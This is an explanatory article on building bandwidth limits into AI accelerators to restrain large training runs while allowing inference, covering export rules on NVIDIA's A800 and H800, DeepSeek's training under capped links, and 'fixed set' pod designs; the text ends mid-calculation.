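# Limits on communication between AI chips, built into the chips themselves

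## What is a limit on chip communication, and why might it restrain AI training?

An interconnect limit caps how fast or how much data an AI chip can exchange with other chips, or how many chips it can exchange data with. Training, the process that produces a model, uses thousands of chips that must share their results every few seconds. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, can be split among many smaller groups of chips that work independently. A tight enough cap on traffic between groups could in theory let the owner keep serving customers but prevent them from pooling the chips to train a large new model. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a cap into the chip itself, but no manufacturer has publicly reported doing so. The case for the idea therefore rests on hardware specifications, calculations and a few small experiments.

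### How a cluster fits together

The basic unit is the accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A node is one server, usually with a few accelerators. A pod is a group of accelerators joined by fast links into one unit, and a cluster is the whole collection that can work on a single job. The largest training runs can use more than 100,000 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

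Data moves through a cluster over three levels of link: inside a server, inside a rack (a cabinet of servers), and across the data centre. Manufacturers quote some speeds in bytes and others in bits (a byte is eight bits), and they sometimes count one direction and sometimes both. The table gives all of NVIDIA's figures in gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each accelerator, adding both directions together. The figures come from NVIDIA's specifications for its eight-GPU servers and its pages on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and that rack's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

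| Level of link | Accelerators on it | Blackwell Ultra generation | Rubin generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | 8 | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
| Inside a rack | 72 | about 1,800 GB/s | 3,000 or 3,600 GB/s |
| Across the data centre | the whole cluster | about 200 GB/s | 400 to 450 GB/s |

Rubin has double entries because NVIDIA's own documents give different figures. The product page lists lower speeds inside the rack, and slightly higher speeds outside it, than NVIDIA's technical post about the platform. In both documents, the bandwidth (data per second) available to each GPU falls at the edge of the rack to between a seventh and a ninth of its level inside.

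Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes a pod of 9,216 accelerators, each with 1,200 GB/s of bandwidth to its neighbours but only 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second to the data-centre network. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced that the newer TPU 8t comes in units of 9,600. What a manufacturer calls a pod can thus be large enough to train a big model on its own, and a limit on communication at its edge would restrain training rather little. The designer of an interconnect limit therefore has to choose the size of the unit as well as the speed at its border.

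### What the chips send each other

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), measure the error, and work backwards to compute a gradient, which contains a number for each parameter giving the direction and size of its correction. The chips then apply the corrections. A single chip has too little memory to hold a large model and would take far too long to train it, so engineers divide the work among many chips, usually in several ways at once.

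In data parallelism, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes different text. The copies compute different gradients, so they have to average them before the next step to stay identical. This exchange is called gradient synchronisation, and the averaging operation is an all-reduce. The amount of data exchanged depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text each copy processed in that step.

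Tensor parallelism splits individual layers of the model across chips. A layer is mostly a multiplication by a large matrix. Each chip stores part of the matrix and computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before the next layer can start. Because the chips sit idle during this exchange, which happens at every layer, engineers run it over the fastest links they have. Pipeline parallelism needs less communication. Each chip holds a run of consecutive layers and sends only the output of its last layer (the activations) to the next chip, which during training sends back a gradient of the same size.

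Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks and each token goes through only a few of them. When the sub-networks are on different chips, each token's activations must travel to the chips that hold the sub-networks it uses, and back. NVIDIA describes this traffic as frequent and bursty, and gives it as a reason for linking all 72 GPUs in a rack directly to one another.

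Inference needs tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism too, because the model is as large as it was in training. But it doesn't need the communication between copies of the model that training does, because copies serving different users have no gradients to average and their outputs don't depend on each other's inputs. The natural place for a limit is therefore between whole copies of a model.

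That only works if a pod can hold a whole copy of the model. If a model were split across pods and represented each token internally as 8,000 two-byte numbers, it would have to send 16 kilobytes between pods for every token. That is about 8,000 times the roughly two bytes the token takes as text, so a limit tight enough to stop training would also slow inference. Current hardware has ample memory to avoid such a split. A 671-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter occupies 1.34 terabytes (TB), while one of NVIDIA's eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra servers has 2.1 TB of memory and the 72-GPU rack has 20 TB of GPU memory, though inference also needs working memory beyond the parameters.

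### The size of the gap

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) works through an example with a model of exactly that size, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The report, published in July 2026 with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the data a group of chips must exchange with other groups to train such a model with the data it must exchange to serve one.

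For training, the gradient has one entry per parameter:

- 671 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 TB, to send in each step, and as much again to receive
- 2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds per step ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, only text crosses the border. The estimate takes a pod of 72 chips, each of which handles 10,000 tokens per second:

- 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes per token ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

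Training exchanges data at about 190,000 times the rate of inference. At the inference rate, the data exchanged in a single ten-second training step would take about three weeks to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin round the two figures to 10¹¹ and 10⁶ and call them imprecise. They measured a gap of similar size on a small test cluster.

Much of the imprecision in these figures doesn't change the conclusion. If a step took 100 seconds instead of ten, the training figure would fall by a factor of ten. If the chips sent gradients at one byte per parameter, it would halve. For inference, the pod has to receive users' prompts as well as send answers. NVIDIA benchmarks its rack on DeepSeek-R1 with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, so if the 10,000 tokens per second count only answers, the true traffic could be five times higher. Together, these errors would shrink the gap by a factor of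 100, but training would still involve well over a thousand times as much traffic as inference.

The training figure assumes that every pod exchanges a correction for every parameter at every step. This fairly describes ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Low-communication training methods are designed to avoid this constant exchange by synchronising groups of chips only once in many steps. LoRA trains a small number of weights in place of the full set, so it has far less to synchronise. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores, most of the work is inference, with a smaller amount of training beside it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave LoRA and reinforcement learning to future work and concede that a limit may not be effective against them. This is a serious gap in the argument because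 reinforcement learning is no longer a marginal part of training. NVIDIA counts fine-tuning and reinforcement after pretraining among the three ways that more computing now yields better models.

The inference figure rests on the assumption that only tokens cross the border, but operators already have reasons to send more. One is to share the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores as it processes text. NVIDIA offers a storage system for Rubin that shares these caches between nodes, and claims it can increase tokens per second by up to five times. The limit would not affect sharing inside a pod, but sharing between pods would require a looser limit, and without it service would be slower. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments did not account for such caching. Loading a model also sends more than tokens across the border, though only briefly. At 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s),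 the 1.34 TB of DeepSeek-R1 would take eleven days to arrive, so any workable limit needs an exception for loading models.

Finally, the whole comparison concerns traffic between pods. Training that fits inside one pod never meets the limit at all.

### Rate, partners and total

A limit can cap the data rate of a link, the number of partners a chip may exchange data with, or the total bytes a chip moves over some period, and each type of limit has different weaknesses.

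A cap on the rate at which chips exchange data slows gradient synchronisation directly, because the chips must wait for the exchange to finish. It does not stop an owner who accepts a longer training run, because the chips can keep sending data continuously at the permitted speed.

A cap on partners restricts which other chips a chip can exchange data with, without slowing the links. This alone may not limit the size of the cluster, because if each chip can exchange data with eight others and the groups overlap, data can pass from group to group. The two main proposals address this differently. In the fixed set described by O'Gara and colleagues, chips communicate at high speed only within a predefined pod and very slowly with everything outside it, which combines a closed list of partners with a cap on the rate. With an adjustable cap, an authority can raise or lower the number of chips,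 or the total bandwidth between them, depending on what the owner is permitted to do.

A cap on total bytes allows short bursts but detects slow accumulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype combines a rate threshold of 1 MB/s with a cap that triggers an alert when traffic reaches 2 GB in an hour. Their monitor takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could fit bursts between readings, but the running total would still reveal them. At 2 GB an hour, sending one full gradient of DeepSeek-R1 would take 28 days. But these thresholds suit a test cluster of two servers with two GPUs each. The 72-chip pod in the worked example would move about 5 GB in an hour of legitimate work.

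### The security tools behind the proposals

A cap is worth little if the owner can switch it off, so the proposals borrow a handful of standard tools from hardware security.

The most basic is the key pair, two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which is kept secret, and a public key, which anyone can see. A device can use the private key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, but not to forge one. If only the chip holds its private key and a registry lists the public one, a valid signature shows that a message came from that chip. O'Gara and colleagues prefer chips to generate their own keys, because a key copied in from outside has existed somewhere else.

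Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, is an obvious place to put a limit, but an owner could try to replace it with a version that has no limit. Secure boot is a check meant to prevent this. Like the chip's other security checks, it depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds the secret keys. The root of trust verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it, and each piece of software then verifies the next. The chip would not start a version with the limit removed, because that version would lack a valid signature.

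One-time fuses are microscopic links that a chip can burn through but never restore. They suit information that must not change, such as the identity of the manufacturer's public key, or the oldest firmware version the chip will still accept, which stops an owner from going back to a version with a known flaw. A chip can also burn fuses one after another to make a counter that only goes up. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using such counters for quantities that change rarely, like the number of licences a chip has used. A count of bytes would rise too quickly for this method.

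Attestation lets someone far away check the result. A verifier sends the device a fresh random number, and the device returns a signed statement containing that number and a measurement of its firmware or settings. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The verifier can then conclude that a genuine chip with approved firmware replied, but not that every figure in the statement is true. If someone has corrupted the data on its way to the signing component, the signature will still be valid but the figure will be wrong.

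Some of these features are already available in products. NVIDIA lists secure boot, firmware authentication and device attestation for the network card in its Rubin systems.

### Why put the limit in the chip?

A rule can forbid owners from connecting more than a certain number of chips, but enforcing it requires someone to know where the chips are and inspect them. Monitoring software on the owner's machines only partly solves this problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own prototype as trivially spoofable, because the party being monitored controls both the software and the hardware that produce the measurements.

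*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses limits on chip-to-chip networking as a way to enforce "compute caps". It gives the main reason for preferring hardware, which is that the restriction keeps working wherever the chip is and whoever owns it. A smuggled or resold accelerator would still be capped. The cap would also not need an on-site inspector, provided that the chip could resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

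Today's chips do not meet that condition. Sastry and colleagues call such enforcement highly speculative and say it cannot work without traditional methods, including checks on the mechanisms themselves. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar point about trusted execution environments, the protected areas where current processors run sensitive code. They say the designers did not build the physical security of these areas for untrusted operators or for years of operation without inspection.

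## What happened when export rules capped chip links, and which proposals followed?

NVIDIA's A800 and H800 chips are the closest thing to an interconnect limit that has reached the market. NVIDIA gave them slower links so that it could keep selling to China under a US export rule. They were cruder than the designs researchers later proposed, because their links to every other chip were slow and no authority could adjust them afterwards. But DeepSeek trained one of the leading models of its day on H800s and published a detailed account of how, which offers some evidence of how a cap affects training.

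### The threshold of October 2022

The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security. In October 2022 the bureau restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once:

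- its inputs and outputs together could transfer 600 GB/s or more, adding both directions, to and from chips other than its working memory
- its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more

Multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits puts chips on one scale, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both reach 4,800. The bureau would by default refuse most licence applications, so in practice the threshold worked as a ban.

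Because both conditions had to hold, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by lowering either number. Buyers of AI chips pay mainly for processing, so slowing the links was the obvious choice. The test did not depend on how many chips a customer connected, although a separate control covered items destined for supercomputers in China.

The bureau applied the test to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a software setting that the owner could change back would not have been enough to comply. The bureau took the rate to be the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Compliance depended on this published specification, with no attestation by the chip and no check after the sale.

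### Two chips made to fit

The A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip that met both conditions, had links of exactly 600 GB/s. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune compared it with the A800, which a Chinese distributor listed at 400 GB/s. NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which closely follows the wording of the rule. This assurance covers programming, but not how NVIDIA fixed the speed or what a well-equipped laboratory would need to undo the limit.

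The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed the next year. AleksandarK reported at the time, in *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*, that it had similar restrictions. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), engineers at DeepSeek, write that the speed of NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, was cut from 900 GB/s to 400. NVIDIA also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers.

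| Original chip | Link speed | Version for China | Link speed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | A800 | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | H800 | 400 GB/s | 56% |

Under the two-part test, only its slower links kept the H800 outside the rule, because its processing power was more than three times the threshold. Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion operations per second on each chip during training, which they reported as 43.73% of the chip's peak on 16-bit numbers. The peak was therefore about 988 trillion, and multiplying by 16 bits gives roughly 15,800 on the rule's measure of processing power.

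### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months, and the whole training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. In the company's own evaluations, the model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time.

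DeepSeek divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so one full set of experts took up 1,024 GPUs. The cluster held two sets. In nearly every layer, each token used eight of 256 specialised experts, many of them in other servers. This created so much traffic between servers that, by DeepSeek's account, communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had done the two in turn, they would have spent around half their time waiting for data.

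The main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, which makes the chips compute and communicate at the same time. Forward and backward passes both consist of attention (the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another), sending tokens to their experts, the experts' computation, and bringing the results back. DualPipe pairs a forward pass on one small batch with a backward pass on another, so that the chip computes on one batch while the other's tokens are travelling, then switches. The schedule also feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline, which reduces idle time but requires each chip to keep two sets of parameters. DeepSeek reported that DualPipe could completely hide the expert and pipeline traffic behind computation.

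DeepSeek could fully hide communication behind computation only if the communication took no longer, so it also reduced the amount of data sent. Data travelled between servers over InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, at 50 GB/s in each direction for each GPU, while NVLink carried about 160 GB/s in practice inside each server. DeepSeek therefore designed the model so that each token could use experts in at most four servers. The token crossed InfiniBand once for each of those servers, and NVLink then carried copies to the GPUs that needed them. DeepSeek also halved the traffic to the experts by sending activations as one-byte instead of two-byte numbers. It kept two-byte numbers for the data sent back, to preserve accuracy.

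DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the limited NVLink bandwidth. This is the clearest example of the cap changing how the company worked. Without tensor parallelism, the engineers had to save memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results when needed instead of storing them.

Moving the data occupied 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each H800, or about 15%. DeepSeek complained that this limited computing throughput and asked manufacturers for separate hardware to do this job. The software was also hard to write, because it needed custom low-level instructions and careful tuning to keep the communication from disturbing the computation. But a company has to do such work only once, and others can reuse it if it is published. DeepSeek released its expert-communication software as open source.

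### How much the case proves

DeepSeek, a capable team, trained a competitive model even though the speed of its chips' fastest links had been cut by more than half. How much the cut slowed training is unknown, because the slowdown factor compares the same training run with and without the limit, and DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s. The 44% utilisation doesn't show the slowdown either. Zhao and colleagues calculated it against the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of its heavy computation in 8-bit numbers, for which the theoretical peak is twice as high.

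The capped link, NVLink, was also probably not the main bottleneck. DeepSeek blamed the one-to-one ratio of computation to communication on expert traffic between servers. That traffic crossed InfiniBand, which NVIDIA had not slowed. Even after the cut, NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand in practice, so it could pass each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing a delay. It needed to reach an average of only two, because each token went to eight experts spread over four servers. An H100 would have made tensor parallelism more attractive but would not have sped up the network between servers, so much of DeepSeek's engineering would have been worthwhile on uncapped chips too.

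The cap was in any case far too loose to interfere with gradient synchronisation, the exchange that later proposals aim to block. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's worked example assumed ten seconds per training step for a model of this size. The real figure was 19.9 seconds. If the exchange were spread evenly over the step and used two bytes per parameter, each chip would have needed to send:

- 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1,024 chips ÷ 19.9 seconds ≈ 66 MB/s

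The InfiniBand connection could carry about 750 times as much. The 2022 rule mildly limited the links inside a server, whereas the later proposals would severely limit communication between large groups of chips. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a severe limit would work. It does show that developers respond to a communication bottleneck by changing the schedule, the number format and even the design of the model until the traffic fits.

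The number of chips seems to have restricted DeepSeek more directly. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints kept the deployment to just over two thousand.

DeepSeek's account also complicates the assumption that a cap would hurt training and spare inference. To generate answers, the company spread the model over at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with a single expert on each GPU. Reading users' prompts took at least 32 GPUs in four servers. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a service of this kind could run if communication were the only constraint. Each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts (eight specialised ones and one that all tokens share). A token is about 7,000 numbers, sent at one byte each and returned at two:

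- 3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds per layer

Two batches take turns, which doubles the time per layer, and over the model's 61 layers this adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token. A user could therefore receive at most 67 tokens per second. On NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, where each GPU can send 900 GB/s, the same calculation gives about 1,200, though Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this figure. Even so, a tight cap at the edge of each server would have forced DeepSeek to find another way to serve the model.

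### Why the bandwidth test disappeared

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the chip test. It had learned that some uncontrolled chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to controlled ones. The H800 fits this description well. The old test covered only chips with both fast links and fast processing, so a manufacturer could sell any amount of processing power by slowing the links.

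The new test had no such exit. It relied on total processing performance, a more precisely defined version of the old product of speed and bit length, and on performance density, which divides that figure by the area of the chip. The strictest controls applied to a data-centre chip if it had either:

- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

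The H800 scored about 15,800, so it exceeded the first threshold regardless of its link speed. A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips, which exporters could sell to China if they notified the bureau and it didn't object within 25 days. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to many more countries because it worried about chips reaching China through them.

The published document is inconsistent about bandwidth. In its reply to a commenter, the bureau says it kept the transfer rate in the revised entry. But in its account of the changes, the bureau removes the old paragraph, including the transfer rate, and lists only performance and density in its place. The reply appears to be an error.

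The density threshold partly replaced the bandwidth threshold. The bureau wanted to prevent customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips and combining them to match a restricted one. A bandwidth threshold makes the combination less efficient, while a density threshold puts the small chips under control as well. Neither fully prevents this. Three chips at 1,600 add up to 4,800, which may be why the bureau chose 1,600, but a chip just below 1,600 escapes both tiers however dense it is.

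Comments on the first rule also showed that a legal limit on bandwidth is hard to define. One commenter asked the bureau to define the transfer rate and explain how to add it up over all inputs and outputs. Another pointed out that programmable chips have no communication capability until someone configures them. A third asked about parts for routers and switches, and the bureau answered that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. Any future cap will need clear answers to the same questions, because an owner can route data through whatever the definition leaves out.

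### The request for a technical solution

When the bureau dropped bandwidth from the test, it asked the public for a better way to use bandwidth. It invited proposals to stop controlled chips "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with an effective limit could then be exempt from the licence requirement. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to take part, because a working limit might reopen a market that the new rule had just closed.

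The bureau sketched a product that could contain up to 256 AI accelerators, along with ordinary processors and network cards, all communicating at high speed. Its traffic with anything outside would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. To enforce this, the devices could identify themselves to one another with cryptographic signatures, each holding its private key in a tamperproof root of trust. This is an early form of the fixed set. Limiting one direction may be enough, because gradient synchronisation requires every group both to send and to receive.

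The example restricts communication at the border of a much larger group of chips, rather than inside the server as with the H800, and the limit is far stricter. If the 1 GB/s applies to the product as a whole, as the wording suggests, each of the 256 accelerators has a share of about 4 MB/s. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had 50 GB/s to the network, or 12,800 times as much. Ordinary training across several such products would be impractically slow, because sending one full gradient of DeepSeek-V3 across the border would take 22 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a training step.

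Training inside one product would remain possible, and the bureau said it wanted to allow small and medium-scale training. That could include a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train. A group of 256 H800s could do the same training in about 15 months if they had enough memory and lost no efficiency. Faster chips would need less time, so a limit on the number of accelerators permits larger training runs with each new generation of hardware unless the authority reduces the size of the group.

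The bureau asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of the time and cost of bringing them to market and of demand for the products. It also invited other hardware-based ideas, and asked what rules might stop cloud companies' customers from training such models on rented chips. Public reporting had identified Chinese companies using data centres outside China, a route that a limit built only into exported chips would leave open.

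### From export control to verification

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, answered the request in January 2024. Like the bureau, they wanted to let manufacturers export chips that could not be used in a large training cluster.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described limits on networking in general as one possible way to enforce caps on computing power. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues widened the purpose again, presenting the fixed set as one of several mechanisms for verifying that AI developers act responsibly, alongside licences that a chip could check for itself. By July 2026, when Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their experiments, the aim was verification as in arms control, where an outside party needs evidence that chips said to be serving users are not training a new model.

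The change of purpose alters what a limit has to withstand. Under export control, the seller's government imposes the limit, and the buyer has a strong incentive to defeat it and can try in private for as long as the chip lasts. A domestic regulator can also send inspectors and impose fines, so the chip need not resist every attack on its own. Parties to an international agreement might accept inspections too, but they would also have to trust the mechanism, because a government is unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that a rival could secretly slow down.

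## How would a fixed set of chips work?

In a fixed set, the manufacturer decides which chips belong together before the owner receives them, and the owner cannot change that choice. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in RAND's answer to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Later papers share the principle but leave much of the procedure unspecified, including how fast the slow connections may be and what happens when a chip breaks.

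### From assembly to shutdown

The process starts at the factory, but O'Gara and colleagues do not specify how a chip would identify its partners. In one simple scheme, each chip would generate its own key pair. The manufacturer would then collect the public keys, sign the list and store a copy on every chip in the set. The list would not have to be secret, because a chip only needs to reject any list without a valid signature.

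The chips then have to identify one another. In the bureau's sketch they do this with cryptographic signatures, which each chip could check against the public keys on its list. Start-up is a good time for this check, because secure boot also verifies the firmware then. But if the chips checked only once, the owner could later move the cables to connect different chips. The original chips would have to repeat the check while running, or encrypt their traffic so that a chip that joined later could not read it.

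A chip that has identified its partners opens its fast links to them and must apply the low rate to every other route out of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could bypass the direct links between chips by sending data through the server's ordinary processor to other accelerators.

Finally, the chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any. The root of trust protects these tests, so an attacker who breaks it can defeat the whole design. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, lists remote security updates among the benefits of a chip's security module. To keep this benefit, a chip in a fixed set would have to accept signed updates and shut down only in response to unsigned ones.

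O'Gara and colleagues also don't say whether the shutdown is permanent. A false alarm could destroy an expensive chip if it is, but an attacker could keep trying if a restart clears it. As a compromise, the chip could drop to the low rate with every other chip, including its former partners, until the manufacturer had examined it. It could still run small models on its own in the meantime.

None of these steps requires the chip to report to anyone, so they suit exports to a buyer who won't admit inspectors. A party to an international agreement, however, would want evidence that the pods are still intact. Remote attestation could provide it, but O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of a pod as an open research question.

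### One gigabyte per second for what?

Descriptions of the fixed set sometimes put the rate of communication outside the set at less than 1 GB/s. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, credits this figure to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) and traces it to the bureau's request for comment. The figure is therefore an example the bureau gave, not an experimental result.

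Ansari does not say whether the limit applies to each chip or to the whole pod. The bureau's wording suggests the whole pod, and the difference is large enough to decide whether the limit works. If a whole set shared 1 GB/s, sending one full gradient of DeepSeek-V3 would take 22 minutes. If each chip in a set of 72 had its own 1 GB/s, it would take far less:

- 1,340 GB ÷ 72 GB/s ≈ 19 seconds

This is about as long as one of DeepSeek's training steps, so engineers could overlap most of the exchange with computation. A rule worded only as "1 GB/s outside the pod" would encourage manufacturers to choose the looser reading. O'Gara and colleagues treat both the pod's size and the outside rate as open questions.

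### Slow cables or slow chips

The design described so far is logical. The chips have fast ports that could connect to anything, but their own circuits or firmware limit the speed. A physical version has no fast path out of the pod.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a version and cites the fixed set as its inspiration. Special networking equipment would offer only two speeds, with a physical switch between them. Chips in the same pod could communicate at a standard high rate, for example 400 gigabits per second. Data entering or leaving the pod would travel at perhaps 1 megabit per second, 400,000 times slower. An inspector could check the arrangement by sight. The proposal needs no changes to the chips, so it could cover accelerators that data centres already have.

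Ideally, the same proposal would set separate limits for data entering and leaving a pod, depending on what the owner says the pod is doing. A pod that writes long answers produces text slowly, so it needs very little outgoing bandwidth. Separate limits would also help with loading models, which could take days at a rate just high enough for inference. A pod could receive a new model over a fast incoming link while its outgoing link stayed too slow to send gradients to other pods.

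The physical version leaves the chips themselves unrestricted, so an owner who expels the inspectors can buy ordinary switches and rewire the building. This makes it a poor fit for exported or smuggled chips, but a reasonable one for an agreement that already allows regular visits.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a worldwide means of pausing AI training, includes both versions. Regulators could start by requiring slow cables or physical separation between pods, which they could introduce quickly. Limits inside the chip would be more robust, but would probably take several years of research and require manufacturers' cooperation. For the physical version, the paper suggests audits, cameras, cable inspections and tamper-resistant enclosures to stop anyone rearranging the chips after an inspector's visit. Its summary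 table estimates that fixed sets need less than a year of further research. That estimate can only refer to cables and network equipment, since the paper expects limits inside the chip to take several years.

Papers use the term "fixed set" for different designs. Al Ramiah and colleagues apply it to any cap on the bandwidth between chips or on the number that can communicate during a training run. The CNAS working paper uses it as another name for "bandwidth bottlenecking", in which only a certain number of chips can communicate at high speed. The exporter can update the technical parameters of that design after the sale, so that policy can keep up with changes in how developers train models. This makes it closer to an adjustable cap. Sastry and colleagues describe even more general limits on networking, which they do not tie to a closed group of chips.

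### How close is it to being built?

Ansari rates each mechanism on a scale of four levels, adapted from the readiness levels that engineers use for new technology:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | working prototypes or products exist |
| Near-term | needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
| Requires R&D | technically plausible, but without a working prototype |
| Speculative | a concept without a clear path to implementation |

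Limits on networking between chips are rated near-term when they cap cluster size through the surrounding infrastructure, but speculative, the lowest level, when they are built into the chip itself. An off-switch built into the chip is rated higher, at "requires R&D". One likely reason is that a researcher has published a detailed circuit design for it.

The rating is low because Ansari assessed the documented state of each proposal and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chips already have secure boot and signed firmware, and some of the steps above need little else, but these separate components don't amount to a design for 72 chips that recognise one another, limit all their other traffic and keep doing both after repairs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a similar verdict, that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals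 rather than designs an engineer could build.

Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements three months later that address part of this problem, but they do not make the chip-level version easier to build.

### Replacing a broken chip

When a chip fails, a set that accepts only its original members can't replace it. O'Gara and colleagues call the failure rate in large clusters "non-negligible" and say that replacement may be a particular challenge for fixed sets. They ask whether the list of permitted chips could be updated securely, but do not propose a method.

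How often a set would need repair depends on the share of chips that fail permanently each year. This is lower than the rate at which faults interrupt a training run, because a restart clears many faults. The following figures are illustrations for a set of 72 chips, not measurements:

| Assumed permanent failures per year | Chips lost per set | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 a year | 17 months |
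| 5% | 3.6 a year | 3 months |
| 10% | 7.2 a year | 7 weeks |

One option is to let the sets shrink as chips fail. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs when it trained its model, so a set of 72 could lose eight chips and still fit that layout. At a failure rate of 5% a year, losing eight would take a little over two years. The owner could also send the whole set back to the factory, but would lose the use of up to 71 working chips while the manufacturer rebuilt it. Adding eight spare chips to the list at assembly would not help much, since the owner could use them from the first day as part of a set of 80.

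Replacing a broken chip properly would require an authority, perhaps the manufacturer, to sign a new list that includes the substitute. The signature alone would not stop the owner from adding chips, because the owner could report a working chip as broken, then install the new list on only half of the other members. Members with the old list would still accept the supposedly broken chip, and members with the new list would accept its substitute. The two halves would still accept each other, because both lists include every chip in both halves. The set would then have 73 working chips, and the owner could add more the same way.

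To prevent this, each list could carry a version number, and chips could refuse to communicate at full speed with any chip whose list has a different number. A counter made of one-time fuses would stop a chip from returning to an earlier version. The authority also wouldn't need to examine the broken chip, because members with the new list would refuse it full speed even if it still worked. The replacement chip would have to leave the factory without a set and communicate slowly with all other chips until a signed list named it.

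The authority would have to sign a new list whenever a failed chip was replaced. For an owner with 100,000 accelerators, 5% of which failed each year, that would be about 14 lists a day. The authority could automate the signing, but then the key would be in regular use and harder to protect than a key in a vault. Anyone who stole the signing key could sign lists of any length unless the chip's hardware also limited the number of entries.

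A fixed set that permits repairs is not entirely fixed, because someone outside the data centre can change which chips belong to it.

### What one set can train alone

The limit does nothing to training inside the set, so the number of members determines how large a model the owner can still train. The arithmetic below assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is about nine times the rate that Zhao and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's H800s, and is meant to represent a recent chip working on short numbers. A rack of 72 would then perform:

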